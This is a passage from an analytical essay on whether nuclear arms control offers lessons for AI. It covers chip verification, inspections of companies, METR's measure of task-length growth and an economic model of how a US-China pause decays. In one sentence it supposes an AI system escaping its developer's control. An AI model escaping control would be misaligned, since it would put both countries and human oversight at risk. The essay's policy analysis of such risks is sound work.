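However, governments can limit one use of a general-purpose technology without limiting the rest. Surgeons and surveyors use lasers, and the 1995 protocol bans only those designed to blind people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that proposals for military AI often take this approach.

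Inspectors could also count advanced chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy depends on tracking them, because they want the United States to keep chips and chipmaking machines away from China. They admit that current controls leak. Singapore, for instance, has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Such leaks are a problem for both export controls and treaties, but export controls can be worthwhile even if they only slow a rival down, while a treaty has to catch a rival that is determined to cheat. Inspectors would also need China's permission to count chips there.

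In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) raise the harder problem of testing whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads, and both sides could accept the reading. No comparable test exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz therefore think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

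### Private companies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most advanced AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased system had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. They conclude that one company can now produce the means for cyberattacks on a scale that no state can match. They also argue that companies keep their systems too secret for anyone to verify an agreement.

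Private ownership does not rule out inspection. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the ban on chemical weapons, and some AI companies already let outsiders in. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent time inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers.

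The trade-off between inspection and secrecy arose here on a small scale, even though the company had invited the inspectors. A Chinese official reading the report would have to take METR's word for much of it. An agreement between governments would probably need inspectors from both countries, or a group that both trusted, to see the evidence.

Commercial interests may also influence the experts. Eoin McNamara argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI experts are closer to such interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. But Wilson found that many nuclear strategists also worked for organisations that developed weapons, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

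### Would a lasting lead make limits unnecessary?

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should try to stay ahead of China in AI instead of negotiating limits. They expect China to cheat on an agreement that American law would make the United States keep, and they think China wants limits mainly because it is behind. They would deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

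A secure lead in AI would remove one of the conditions behind the nuclear agreements. Boudreaux argues, according to Hatz, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If one country could stay well ahead in AI, it would have little reason to accept limits, and its rival would suspect, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that any limits the leading country proposed were meant to preserve its lead.

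But the lead would have to last. General Groves expected the atomic monopoly to last twenty years, and it lasted four. Finke puts the current American lead in AI at around seven months. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its system on the output of Western ones, so chip controls would not prevent every way of catching up.

Both countries may also be vulnerable to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, whichever of them is ahead. Boudreaux thinks broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means. American strategists had worked out such an idea for nuclear weapons by about 1960, so the lack of one for AI seems to be a reason to start work on the concept rather than give up on agreements.

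### Which nuclear comparisons help?

Hatz finds that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. It gives them concepts such as deterrence and stability, warns them about approaches that failed, and shows that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals. A comparison is much weaker when somebody uses it as a template to copy:

| Comparison | How it helps | Where it breaks down |
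|---|---|---|
| Uranium and chips | Both are physical inputs that governments can try to control | Chips give off no radiation, and people can copy a trained AI system |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency and an AI agency | It suggests tasks, such as setting standards and inspecting | Software changes quickly, and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules |
| Mutual assured destruction and MAIM | It helps people ask whether either side gains by acting first | AI projects are not retaliatory weapons |
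| The 1946 plan and international control of AI | It warns against proposals that lock in one country's lead | The plan failed, so it is weak evidence that a similar one would work |
| The nuclear arms race and competition in AI | It fits some military uses | Most AI has civilian uses, so scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole |

By this test, MAIM is useful for asking who could damage what, but its name does not make it as stable as nuclear deterrence. The comparison has also helped critics of an "IAEA for AI" identify which of the agency's methods would fail and why.

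Hatz's review may make the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is. It left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. That was sensible for a review of lessons, but it probably excluded some authors who had concluded that nuclear history offers none. Hatz also notes that the world has no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Researchers may therefore find warnings from nuclear history more persuasive than governments do.

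### AI's pace and the historical gaps

Even a good comparison is of limited use if the technology changes before anyone can apply it. METR measures progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

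At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. The talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took 30 months. In that time, AI would go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about eight weeks of full-time work. Over the nine years between the first atomic bomb and Dulles's doctrine, task length would double 30 times, growing by a factor of about a billion, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

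The historical gaps measure how long governments took to act, while METR's figure measures how fast a technology improves. The growth of nuclear arsenals is a fairer comparison for METR's figure. The US arsenal grew from about two bombs in 1945 to more than 30,000 in 1966, doubling on average about every 18 months. Nuclear negotiators therefore also faced exponential growth, though doubling the number of warheads does not affect security in the same way as doubling task length.

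Judging by METR's figure, a limit based on what AI can do would probably go out of date quickly. If negotiators banned systems that could handle tasks of a certain length and took a year to finish the treaty, ordinary systems might by then handle tasks ten times as long as when talks began.

The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would change the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling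 time.

The trend's implications for security are less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems remain weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked some systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Strategy and diplomacy need much judgment, and a longer task length does not show how useful AI would be in a war.

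The pace could also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's systems have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If that contribution keeps growing, governments will have less time than the current trend suggests.

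### How a pause can run out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why a pause in AI development might only postpone the problem of time, not solve it. Gan, an economist, imagines two rival countries that both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months.

In Gan's example, if the trailing country secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Its progress slows because about four-fifths of it at first comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

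If it waits a year before cheating, it has four times as many chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, so the country does its own research twice as fast and catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The gap between the countries' AI systems has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

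Gan then asks whether each country would still choose to keep the agreement. Like Dodge and Hochberg, Gan assumes that a country will cheat if nobody is watching, but applies this to both sides. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances and its rival does not respond in time. If monitors catch it in time, the rival resumes work and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because a cheating country then gets an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

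As the time to respond shrinks, monitors have to work harder to keep that 32 per cent chance. Halving the time doubles the cost. A country gains 1.5 units by pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
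| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, at month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Two changes extend the agreement:

- The follower could match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking that it does. This makes the pause safer, so each country values it more and has less reason to cheat. In the example, the risk of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.
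- Monitoring could cost half as much. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8. The agreement does not fail at that point. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before then.

### What the months depend on

Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration and does not offer the results as forecasts. Other plausible inputs give very different dates:

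| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Cooperation never starts |
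| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

How much countries value control and survival matters a great deal, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide these values. The underlying scenario puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race. If governments believed that, the leading country would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to resume racing would not be credible. Cooperation would then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

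Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself. In the example, a leader that never noticed the cheating would still reach the most advanced AI first after resuming on schedule, so a government that cared only about finishing first would worry less than the model assumes. A government would worry more if it feared that a rival would use a brief lead in a war.

The model leaves out some of the hardest problems with monitoring. In the model, inspectors never raise false alarms, and inspections cost money but don't expose military secrets. If monitoring did expose secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue it often does, each country would accept less of it and cooperation would end sooner.

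Agreement may not be easiest between equals. In Gan's model, a close rival can catch up faster, so the agreement needs more monitoring from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. In that case, cooperation could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's measures could support an agreement like this one. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, for example through chip controls, adds about 1.3 months to its catch-up time in the model. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, so protecting research may help more than restricting chips. However, Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either, and China might refuse to join an agreement while the United States was tightening controls on it.

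The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, far longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or resuming development earlier. The two countries could also agree to stop adding chips. In the model, only the growth of compute shortens the response time during a pause, so a verified limit on chips would keep it from shrinking.
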